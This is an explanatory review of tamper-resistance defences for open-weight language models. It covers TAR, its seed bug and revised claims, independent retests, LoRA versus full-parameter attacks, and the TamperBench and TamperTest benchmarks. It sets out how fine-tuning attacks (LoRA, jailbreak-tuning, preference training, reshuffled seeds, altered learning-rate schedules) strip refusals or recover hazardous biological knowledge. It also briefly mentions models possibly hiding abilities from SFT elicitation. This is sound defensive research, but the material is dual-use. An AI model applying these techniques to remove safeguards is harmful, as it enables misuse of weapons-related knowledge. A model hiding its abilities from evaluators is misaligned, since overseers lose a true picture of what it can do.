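Zhang and colleagues also attacked and repaired Llama 3.1 with ORPO five times in a row. Each repair trained a new adapter on top of weights that already contained the attack's adapter, so it counteracted the earlier change without removing it. With safe-rlhf as the repair data, each new attack did less damage than the last, but each repair also restored less safety, and the benchmark scores slowly declined. The best repairs used the attack's own pairs with the labels swapped back, but even these did not return the model to its original state. Gong and colleagues also saw their attacks weaken over three rounds. Their repair method kept working on Llama 2 and Beaver, but Mistral remained difficult to restore.

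## A defence trained against simulated attacks: TAR

The developer of an open-weight model cannot make other people fix their copies, so it has to build any protection into the weights before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which they describe in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During safety training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, measures how much of the safeguard remains, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. In the paper's tests, TAR resisted most full-parameter attacks, but LoRA attacks largely broke its safeguard on biological knowledge. Other researchers then broke that safeguard by rerunning some of the paper's full-parameter attacks with the training data in a different order.

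Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to two safeguards in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from 2024. The first was the model's refusals, and the second, which takes up most of the paper, was a restriction on its expert knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They created this restriction by unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while leaving the rest. They measured the result with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to the hazardous material without asking for that material directly.

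### The training procedure

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. For refusals, this is the model's existing safety training, and for hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a form of unlearning they call Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random pattern to each token and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text match those patterns, while further training on harmless text preserves the model's other abilities. Random Mapping lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that fine-tuning could also undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps.

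The next stage is meant to make the safeguard last. Let $\theta$ be the model's current weights. The researchers copy the model and attack the copy with full-parameter SFT on hazardous text for 64 steps, which they call the inner loop. At intervals during the attack, they test the copy on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on. The tamper-resistance loss, $L_{\text{TR}}$, is high when the attack has weakened the safeguard. They then discard the copy and adjust the original weights to reduce this loss, which is one step of the outer loop. Over many such steps, TAR looks for the weights that minimise

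$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}$ is an average over the attacks. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

To adjust $\theta$, the researchers need to know how a small change to it would affect the loss after the attack. If the attack changes the weights by $\delta$, so that the attacked weights are $\theta' = \theta + \delta$, the exact gradient is

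$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \delta) = \left(I + \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

The term $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ measures how the attack's change to the weights would differ if the starting weights were slightly different. Calculating it for billions of weights is impractical, so TAR leaves it out and uses only $\nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$. This means TAR computes a change that would help restore the safeguard in the attacked copy, then applies it to the original weights. The approximation comes from meta-learning, which usually looks for weights from which later training will succeed quickly, but TAR uses it to look for weights from which the attacker's training will fail.

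The second term in the objective preserves general ability:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{start}}(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

For each harmless text $x$, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The other term penalises the model if its activations, $h_\theta(x)$, move away from those it had when this stage began, $h_{\text{start}}(x)$. Without this penalty, a model could resist attacks by becoming useless.

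The procedure takes a lot of computation. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers ran 750 outer steps, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. When they varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, the longer ones gave better protection, keeping a test attacker's loss high for longer.

Tamirisa and colleagues chose an $L_{\text{TR}}$ that rewards high entropy, which means spreading probability evenly over all possible next tokens. They did so because a model rewarded for making the attacker's loss as high as possible learned to make the loss jump in the first few steps of an attack but did little to keep it high afterwards. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so an even spread gives the correct token a loss of $\log 128{,}256$, or about 11.8. In one test attack on the finished model, the loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps,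 which corresponds to a typical probability below one in a thousand for the correct token. The same attack on a model protected by another unlearning method brought the loss down to a level that indicated recovered knowledge in fewer than 20 steps.

### DPO as the outer loss

For refusals, the tamper-resistance loss is a DPO loss in the usual direction, with the refusal as the preferred response. The simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on harmful answers with SFT, and the defender then computes the loss on that copy. The DPO reference is the model before TAR. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m')$, where $m'$ is the DPO margin in favour of the refusal, calculated with the attacked weights $\theta'$.

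The reference model's preference for refusals, which can make reverse DPO stop too early, helps the defender here. In the earlier invented example, reverse DPO had almost stopped changing the model while the refusal was still far more likely than the harmful answer. If a simulated attack on TAR changed the two probabilities by the same amounts, $m'$ would be −3, the defender's loss would be about 3.05, and the factor that scales the gradient would be 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. The defender's loss falls below 0.69 only if the attacked copy favours the refusal more strongly than the reference model did.

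By the end of training, the refusal beat the harmful answer in nearly every comparison throughout the simulated attacks, so this objective was almost fully met. Tamirisa and colleagues then ran five new attacks with a different set of harmful examples and tested the models on HarmBench's harmful requests, combined with jailbreaks.

| Model | MT-Bench score | Jailbreak success before fine-tuning | Average success after fine-tuning |
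|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| The same model with TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |
| The same model with Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 7B with RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |

Two other defences, Representation Rerouting and RepNoise, change how a model represents harmful material. TAR had the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning, but only 8.6 points below ordinary refusal training. It also made the model worse at conversation and more than doubled the success of jailbreaks against the unmodified weights. Tamirisa and colleagues did not prioritise jailbreak resistance and suggest combining TAR with a defence such as Representation Rerouting. All five attacks used full-parameter SFT, so the results do not cover adapter attacks on TAR's refusals or reverse DPO.

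A model can meet the defender's training objective in almost every simulated attack and still comply with most harmful requests after a different attack. The simulated attacks were also shorter than the test attacks and used different data, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

### The original claims and their revision

TAR did much better at protecting the restriction on hazardous knowledge, although the paper's claims changed between versions. In the first version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested the biosecurity model against 28 attacks, most with 1,000 training steps and two with 5,000. They concluded that TAR could withstand attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

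The researchers later found a fault in their testing. Training software usually shuffles the examples into a random order determined by a number called a seed, but a bug had replaced the researchers' seeds with a default one. The test attacks had therefore used only orderings of the data that had already appeared in TAR's simulated attacks. After the bug was fixed, the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the data. In the published version, the researchers claim resistance for 500 steps, leave out the two 5,000-step attacks, and average three runs of each of the remaining 26. They also retrained the models after discovering hazardous material in the supposedly harmless data.

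The table gives the published results. Accuracy after an attack is an average over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The MMLU scores exclude questions related to the restricted subject.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP with TAR, before attacks | WMDP with TAR, after attacks | MMLU, no defence | MMLU with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
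| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The same biosecurity attacks raised the scores of models trained with four other unlearning methods to between 61% and 66%. The biosecurity results are the most informative because the undefended model scored highest in that subject. It scored below 50% in the other two, so an attacker had less knowledge to recover.

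This protection lowered the model's MMLU score by 10.6 points on average. Developers can make the defence milder by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. In one biosecurity test, this raised the MMLU score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised average accuracy on hazardous questions after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. Without TAR's initial unlearning step, the model scored 47.3% on the hazardous questions before any attack, but its average after the attacks was 35.5%, almost the same as with unlearning. Almost all the resistance to fine-tuning therefore came from training against simulated attacks.

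TAR seems to keep attackers from recovering hazardous knowledge partly by making the attacked model worse at everything. When hazardous knowledge stayed low after an attack, the model's scores on harmless subjects were low as well. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. But they acknowledge that it could also affect a harmless user whose training data happened to include some of the restricted material. Training on unrelated data did not cause this problem. After fine-tuning on economics texts, the biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

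### Adapter attacks

Every attack that TAR simulated during training changed all the model's weights. In each subject, only two of the test attacks trained a LoRA adapter, and they were among the most damaging. In biosecurity, they raised accuracy to 68% and 62%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. The four other unlearning methods reached 69% to 72% under the same two attacks, so TAR lost almost all of its advantage. The LoRA attacks did less damage in the other subjects, reaching 38% and 32% in chemical security and 36% and 34% in cybersecurity.

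Averaging over all the attacks obscures this difference. In biosecurity, the 24 full-parameter attacks averaged about 32% and the two LoRA attacks 65%, which gives an overall average of 35%. If the two types of training counted equally, the average would be about 49%.

The first version of the paper states that TAR was "currently not robust" to adapter attacks, while the published version says that TAR's resistance to them varies. The published version also reports that TAR was weak against some full-parameter attacks whose learning-rate settings differed from those in the simulations. Four such attacks raised biosecurity accuracy to between 52% and 61%. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR is sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks.

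The researchers expect that future work could easily fix these gaps, because they had already fixed one. An earlier version of TAR failed against a type of full-parameter attack that was missing from its simulations. Adding that type reduced accuracy after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. This is good evidence that a known weakness can be patched. But a developer has to anticipate attacks before releasing the weights, and an attacker can then look for one that the developer left out. The researchers did not test a version of TAR that simulated adapter attacks.

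### Independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the weights that the original researchers had released and discussing their implementation with them. For TAR, they examined only the biosecurity model, because the reported benefit for refusals was marginal.

Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the original full-parameter attacks five times each, using the original code and changing only the seed. The model's accuracy was about 25% before the attacks, and the first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely while the other raised it to about 45%. These results all fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, but for each attack the best of the five runs exceeded 60%, which is close to the original Llama model's accuracy.

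This variation is much more useful to an attacker than an average suggests. As an invented example, suppose that an attack works in one run out of five. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs works is

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

The chance that at least one run succeeds is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. The attacker can test each resulting model and keep the best one. Averaging over three seeds, as the published version of TAR does, gives a better estimate of a typical run but doesn't measure this risk.

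*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT thesis, tested TAR with both full-parameter and parameter-efficient attacks. It found that the same attack could succeed from some random starting points and fail from others. Models trained with TAR were still more resistant than a model with no safeguard, but Zhang considers the inconsistency a critical weakness because one successful run is enough to produce a model that others can misuse.

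Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues rewrote the attack code using a standard training library and got more consistent success with the same settings. Changing the learning rate schedule also largely restored the hazardous knowledge every time. They confirmed that switching from full-parameter training to LoRA largely broke the safeguard. They criticise the original paper for giving this result too little prominence, because the two most effective attacks make up only a fourteenth of an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of the 28 applied the same basic method to the same dataset with different settings, so the number of attacks overstated their variety.

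Qi and colleagues also investigated why TAR sometimes worked. In the attacks that sometimes failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, and the loss jumped. They suspect that these steps changed the weights enough to damage the whole model. When they prevented the jump, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge returned. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen the entropy objective to avoid a defence that obstructed only the first steps of an attack, but this result suggests that the released model's defence still depended heavily on obstructing those steps.

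The unlearning had evidently hidden the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues trained the model only on harmless text that the unlearning was supposed to leave alone, and its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered, even though this text could not have taught it the missing facts. An earlier release of the TAR model revealed some of the same knowledge without any further training. It scored near 25% when questions came in the standard format, but above 45% when they came in Llama 3's usual chat format and the researchers read its full answers. The retrained model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

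RepNoise, which was designed to protect refusals, failed in similar ways. Its original tests used unshuffled training data, so repeated attacks gave identical results. When the data was shuffled, at two of the three learning rates tested, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model that had been attacked. Training the defended model on just 100 harmless examples also largely undid its refusal of harmful questions.

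These tests do not contradict every claim in the published version of TAR. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps, while the revised claim covers 500, and at that length Tamirisa and colleagues found consistent protection against most of the attacks they tried. The LoRA result is a problem even for the narrower claim, because the published tests include it at 500 steps.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand. They compare this to safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Tamirisa and colleagues similarly concede that TAR increases the effort an attack initially requires, but that attackers can eventually get around it, and that nobody can recall the weights once they do.

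### Full-parameter tests and adapter attacks

It may seem odd that LoRA could break a defence that most full-parameter attacks could not, since every LoRA update is also a possible full-parameter update. If $H(W)$ measures how much hazardous knowledge a model shows with weights $W$, then

$$\max_{\Delta}\, H(W + \Delta) \;\ge\; \max_{A,\,B}\, H(W + BA)$$

The left side is the best result over every change $\Delta$, and the right side is the best over changes an adapter can make. The best full-parameter attack is at least as strong as the best LoRA attack, because an attacker can merge any adapter into the weights. A defence that withstood every full-parameter update would therefore also withstand every adapter.

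The argument applies in reverse to TAR's biosecurity results. LoRA attacks reached 68% and 62% accuracy, so there must be full-parameter updates that do the same, but most full-parameter training runs did not find one.

The inequality compares the best possible updates, but an experiment measures only the update that a particular training run reaches. Each training step is chosen from the gradient at the current weights, and a run can break the model before it reaches a good update. Imagine a model with two weights, both starting at 0, whose safeguard fails at (3, 0). An adapter can change only the first weight, so it moves along that weight to (3, 0). Full-parameter training could also reach (3, 0), but the gradient at the start points mostly along the second weight, so the first step goes to (0.1, 5), where the model no longer works.

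The difference between the paths begins with the first step. Let $G$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to a weight matrix, and $\eta$ the learning rate. A basic full-parameter step changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero as well, so only $B$ moves. It becomes $-\eta G A^\top$, and the change to the matrix is $BA$:

$$\text{full-parameter:} \quad \Delta W = -\eta G$$

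$$\text{LoRA:} \quad \Delta W = -\eta G A^\top A$$

Multiplying by $A^\top A$ removes the part of the gradient outside the few input directions that $A$ uses. If TAR's protection came from very large early gradients, an adapter might avoid much of the damage by passing on only a small part of them. This could explain the LoRA results, but neither group of researchers tested it. The algebra also leaves out the rescaling that most training software applies to each step.

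TAR trains a model specifically to resist full-parameter fine-tuning runs. A model trained to resist one kind of run may do well in tests of that kind and still be vulnerable to others, so the tests most similar to the simulated attacks are the least informative about other attacks.

AntiDote, a defence presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead trains a model against LoRA adapters generated during training. This addresses the type of attack that TAR's simulations left out, but resistance to adapters does not guarantee resistance to full-parameter training, because a LoRA adapter can make only a small part of the updates available to an attacker who can change every weight.

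## What TamperBench and TamperTest include and leave out

Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Research groups have also chosen their own attacks, models and measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

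Two frameworks from 2026 try to test many models the same way. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests after tampering. TamperTest, by Dahlgren and Muhamed, measures how much hazardous biological knowledge a model shows as an attacker trains it. Neither includes reverse DPO or any other preference-based attack, and TamperTest also leaves out adapters.

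| | TamperTest | TamperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard under test | Absence of hazardous biological knowledge | Refusals |
| Models | 11, with up to 8 billion parameters | 21, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and a few runs on two larger ones |
| Training objective | Next-token prediction | SFT |
| Weights that change | All | All, or only a LoRA adapter |
| Attack settings | Fixed, apart from one check | 40 trials for most pairs of attack and model |
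| Treatment of lost ability | Lowers the score | Disqualifies a trial if the loss exceeds 10% |
| When testing happens | Every 100 steps | At the end of each trial |

### TamperTest's score

Dahlgren and Muhamed assume that a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model and that an attacker with the weights wants to restore it. The attacker trains the whole model, updating every weight, to predict the next token of new text, as in pretraining. The framework has four versions of this attack, each using different text and lasting 500 steps.

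The framework tests the model before the attack and after every 100 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP's biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, on ARC (a set of school science questions) and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) multiplies safety by capability at each point in the attack and adds up the results over time:

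$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Here $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the length of the attack. With $T = 500$, the formula would give the tested models scores between about 70 and 180. The reported scores are all below 0.4, so time must have been measured as a fraction of the whole attack, although this is not stated in the paper.

Three invented models show how the score behaves. Each begins with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6, for a product of 0.42. Two keep their capability while their safety falls to 0.3, one late in the attack and the other within 100 steps. The remaining model never shows the hazardous knowledge. Its safety rises to 0.75, the level expected from guessing, but its capability drops to 0.2 within 100 steps. The table gives the product at each test.

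| Invented model | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses safety late | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Loses safety early | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Loses capability | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Each interval between tests is a fifth of the attack. Drawing straight lines between the points gives the model that loses safety late a score of

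$$0.2 \times \left[\frac{0.42 + 0.18}{2} + 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.24\right] = 0.36$$

Testing only at the start and end would give the two models that lose safety the same rating, though one stays safe much longer. The model that loses its capability gets the lowest score, despite being the safest of the three.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability before adding up because averaging the two separately could hide a bad model. Suppose a model has a safety of 0.8 and a capability of 0.2 in the first half of an attack, and the reverse in the second half. Both averages are 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the model's TRI is only 0.16 because it was never safe and capable at the same time.

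### TamperTest's results

Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added defence, came first with a score of 0.358. A version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR came last. The paper gives TAR two scores, 0.145 in its ranking and 0.161 in the text, and neither fits its other figures, which put TAR's average safety over the attack at 0.917 and its average capability at 0.144. The TRI multiplies capability by safety, which cannot exceed 1, so TAR's score should be below 0.144. The error does not affect TAR's rank, since the next-lowest model scored 0.194.

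TAR's safety figure is also too high to come from missing knowledge alone, because it corresponds to an accuracy of about 8% on questions where guessing scores 25%. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers. Hossain and colleagues observed this problem in a released TAR model, which left out the letter of its chosen answer in 22% of its MMLU-Pro responses. When they replaced the scoring program with a language model, the score rose from 18% to 24%, still far below the 40% or more of the other defended models. Bad formatting therefore explains some but not most of TAR's apparent loss of ability.

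Some differences in the ranking are also too small to interpret. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a defence that disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that the LAT version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 0.321, outperformed the undefended baseline, which scored 0.316. But changing a single training setting moved the baseline's score from 0.314 to 0.292, a shift about four times as large as LAT's lead. The baseline was also a different model, Llama 3.1, and each benchmark used only 100 questions, which adds uncertainty.

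Eight of the eleven models had no added defence, so nobody had removed their biological knowledge. Their scores depend heavily on how strong they already were in biology relative to other subjects. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest, but did not test, that Phi-3-Mini did well because of its carefully produced synthetic training data, which may have had an effect like filtering hazardous material out of pretraining.

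### How TamperBench finds the strongest attack

TamperBench has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmful examples, one with full-parameter training and the other with LoRA. A third uses full-parameter training on translations of those examples. Three are types of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak wording to the harmful examples and trains a LoRA adapter. Two train on harmless text, one with full-parameter training and the other with LoRA, to represent customers who weaken safeguards by accident. The last, an embedding attack, searches for internal inputs that make the model comply, without changing its weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning can also fail without any training.

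For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the framework runs 40 trials with different training settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Let $S_i$ be the StrongREJECT score after trial $i$, $U_i$ the MMLU-Pro score after that trial, and $U_0$ the MMLU-Pro score before the attack. The reported result is

$$\max_{i\,:\;U_i \,\ge\, 0.9\,U_0} S_i$$

This is the highest score within the 10% limit on lost ability. Searching over settings makes an attack less likely to look weak merely because someone chose poor ones.

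| Malicious fine-tuning attack | Weights trained | Mean StrongREJECT score over 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | LoRA adapter | 0.84 |
| Harmful examples | All | 0.82 |
| Harmful examples | LoRA adapter | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | LoRA adapter | 0.79 |
| Harmful examples in translation | All | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | LoRA adapter | 0.76 |

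At least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Smaller models scored lower, but they were not safer. After the malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused at almost the same rate, 12% and 10%, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing.

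This also complicates the question of whether a developer's post-training makes a model harder to tamper with. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models usually ended up with lower scores than their base versions. For example, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. The Llama 3 family showed the opposite pattern. After tampering, its instruction-tuned models refused about as often as the base models but generally gave better answers to harmful requests, because they had learned to follow instructions. Yi and colleagues had seen something similar when they attacked both versions of Llama 2.

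### LoRA against full-parameter training

The LoRA and full-parameter attacks on harmful examples can be compared directly because they used the same examples and supervised loss, and each had 40 trials per model. Their mean scores were 0.81 and 0.82, so an attacker who trains only an adapter loses almost no effectiveness when the aim is to remove refusals. Individual models can still differ from these averages over 21 models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2, which TamperBench did not include, resisted SFT through an adapter much better than full-parameter SFT.

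The two scores may also be close because of a ceiling effect. Once a model complies with nearly every request, its StrongREJECT score can vary only with the quality of its answers. If refusals are easy to remove, two attacks of quite different strength could both score near the top of the scale.

Recovering missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, so the near-equality may not hold for it. It did not hold for TAR's biosecurity safeguard, where the LoRA attacks did better. TamperTest covers this kind of safeguard but has no adapter attack, so it cannot provide the comparison. The near-equality also provides no evidence about training objectives, since both attacks used SFT.

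Hossain and colleagues ran a few tests on larger models. With LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, while Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83. The strongest type of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.88 on Qwen3-32B and 0.89 on Qwen3-8B. Greater size evidently did not protect these models, but the results don't show that larger models are easier to attack, because the larger models had only 30 trials per attack and their LoRA runs used a different set of harmful examples from the main comparison. They did not run full-parameter attacks on the larger models, so those attacks can be compared directly with LoRA only up to 8 billion parameters.

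### Defences under TamperBench's search

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. Most of the defences made little difference. Contrastive representation learning (CRL), which groups a model's internal representations of harmful requests so that the model cannot answer them in detail, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

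TAR had a clearer effect, lowering the highest score any attack achieved from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score. The TAR model starts at 18%, and 10% of that is about 10 of the test's 560 questions, so an attack that reduced its correct answers by 11 would not count. The damage done by TAR does not affect its StrongREJECT result, so a reader has to look at the two scores together. TamperTest's formula includes this damage automatically, which is why TAR looks like a partial success in TamperBench and comes last in TamperTest.

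The size of TAR's benefit also depends on which model scores the responses. The results above come from GPT-4o mini, which rated each response for refusal, specificity and convincingness. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained to predict the overall score. By this measure, TAR's average after malicious attacks was 0.41 and the undefended model's was 0.76, a much larger gap than with GPT-4o mini.

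The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-8B. Four of the defences, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, left the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores below 10%, and the attacks still raised the average StrongREJECT score to at least 0.70.

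Some of these failures may be partly due to how the researchers applied the defences. They used the default settings from the original papers, with a few changes, and those settings were not always suitable. CTRL rewrites safety training data to make the training harder to undo. The rewriting did not cause the damage to the model, because ordinary SFT on the same data without rewriting was just as damaging. RSN-Tune, which trains only selected parts of the network, showed no benefit against harmless fine-tuning in their tests, even when they ran its original code.

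Several of the defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the researchers also tried a much shorter LoRA attack in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. They tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR against it. Booster, which trains a model so that one step of harmful fine-tuning gains little, cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. The simplified TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model. The results could still matter to a fine-tuning service that limits how long customers can train and screens out most harmful data, but not to the developer of an open-weight model.

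### Possible reasons for the omissions

Hossain and colleagues describe an attacker who can modify the model in any way, and they aim to measure the greatest damage that a varied set of attacks can do. Yet all eight of their fine-tuning attacks use a supervised loss, and they do not explain why none uses preference training. Dahlgren and Muhamed do not explain why they tested only full-parameter training. Both groups built their software so that others can add attacks, and TamperBench may now include more attacks than the paper lists.

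Hossain and colleagues ran the embedding attack with a single group of settings because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. This is the closest thing to a stated reason for the choices described here, though it concerns a different attack. All other explanations in this section are inferences.

Cost is the most likely one. If all nine attacks had received 40 trials on each of the 21 models, the total would have been $40 \times 21 \times 9 = 7{,}560$ runs. With the embedding attack run once per model, it was

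$$40 \times 21 \times 8 + 21 = 6{,}741$$

Each further attack with a full search would add 840 runs. Testing reverse DPO and ORPO, each with full-parameter training and with LoRA, would add 3,360 runs, increasing the total by about half. This explains why a benchmark has to limit the number of attacks, but not why it should include three types of jailbreak-tuning and no preference training. The benchmark also includes the embedding attack, which takes a lot of compute, without a full search. A few trials of ORPO on a few models would have been feasible.

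Preference training needs two responses for each request, one more than SFT. In an attack on refusals, the extra response is a refusal, and Yi and colleagues used refusals that each model produced itself. The added computation is a larger burden than the added data, because the model has to process both responses and DPO also needs probabilities from a reference model.

A benchmark designer might also have decided that reverse DPO was too weak to include, because it hardly affected Llama 2's refusals in early results. That would be reasonable for reverse DPO on those models, but not for preference training in general, since Zhang and colleagues found that ORPO, another preference-training method, was the strongest of six methods on average.

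Average strength is also the wrong standard for a benchmark that looks for the worst case. TamperBench reports the highest score that any attack achieves on each model, so a new attack matters only where it beats all the others. If $S_{\text{new}}$ is its score on a model and $S_{\max}$ the previous highest, it raises the result by

$$\max(0,\; S_{\text{new}} - S_{\max})$$

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, adding ORPO to the SFT attacks would not have raised the highest unsafety score on Llama 3.1, Mistral or GLM-4, because some form of SFT scored at least as high. On Gemma 2, it would have raised the highest score from 0.51 to 0.80. Their SFT attacks did not get 40 trials per model, so a thorough search might have closed some of that gap.

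By the same reasoning, the omission matters little for most of TamperBench's undefended models. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached at least 0.86, so a new attack could raise their scores by at most 0.14. The omission matters more for the defended models, especially TAR, whose highest score was 0.76. A defence designed around SFT might also do worse against a different objective, and TamperBench has no attack that would test this.

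The justification for leaving out adapters is more theoretical, and it compares only the best attacks of each kind. The best full-parameter attack is at least as strong as the best adapter attack. The same argument would extend to reverse DPO, which also ends with weights that another method could have found. In practice, Tamirisa and colleagues had more success against TAR's biosecurity safeguard with LoRA than with most full-parameter attacks. TamperTest includes a TAR model but cannot detect this weakness in it. In TamperBench, the attack with the highest average also trained an adapter, but it used different examples from the ordinary full-parameter attack, so the adapter may have had little to do with its success.

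There is some evidence that a few attacks can represent many. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al.) compared eleven attacks and found that models' resistance to them varied along only a small number of dimensions. If this held for every kind of tampering, a model's results on some attacks would largely predict its results on the rest. Gemma 2 gives reason to doubt that it does, because the model strongly resisted SFT with LoRA, yet ORPO easily removed its refusals.

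TamperTest's choice of objective is better justified. A model can learn missing knowledge from text that contains it, and next-token training directly raises the probability of that text. Preference training compares two responses, and there is no obvious response to mark as worse when the model does not know the answer rather than refusing to give it. An attacker could pair correct answers with incorrect ones, but this seems a roundabout way to teach facts. This reasoning does not justify leaving out adapters, which can use the same next-token objective. It also does not apply to TamperBench, since refusals are the natural counterpart to harmful answers in a preference pair.

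Some evaluators have good reason to consider only SFT. A developer may use SFT to reveal abilities that a model might be hiding, and then needs to know only whether the model could resist SFT. The LessWrong forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* covers only this case and states that its results do not apply to other training protocols. An outside attacker can also use training methods other than SFT.

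### Attackers who take the defence into account

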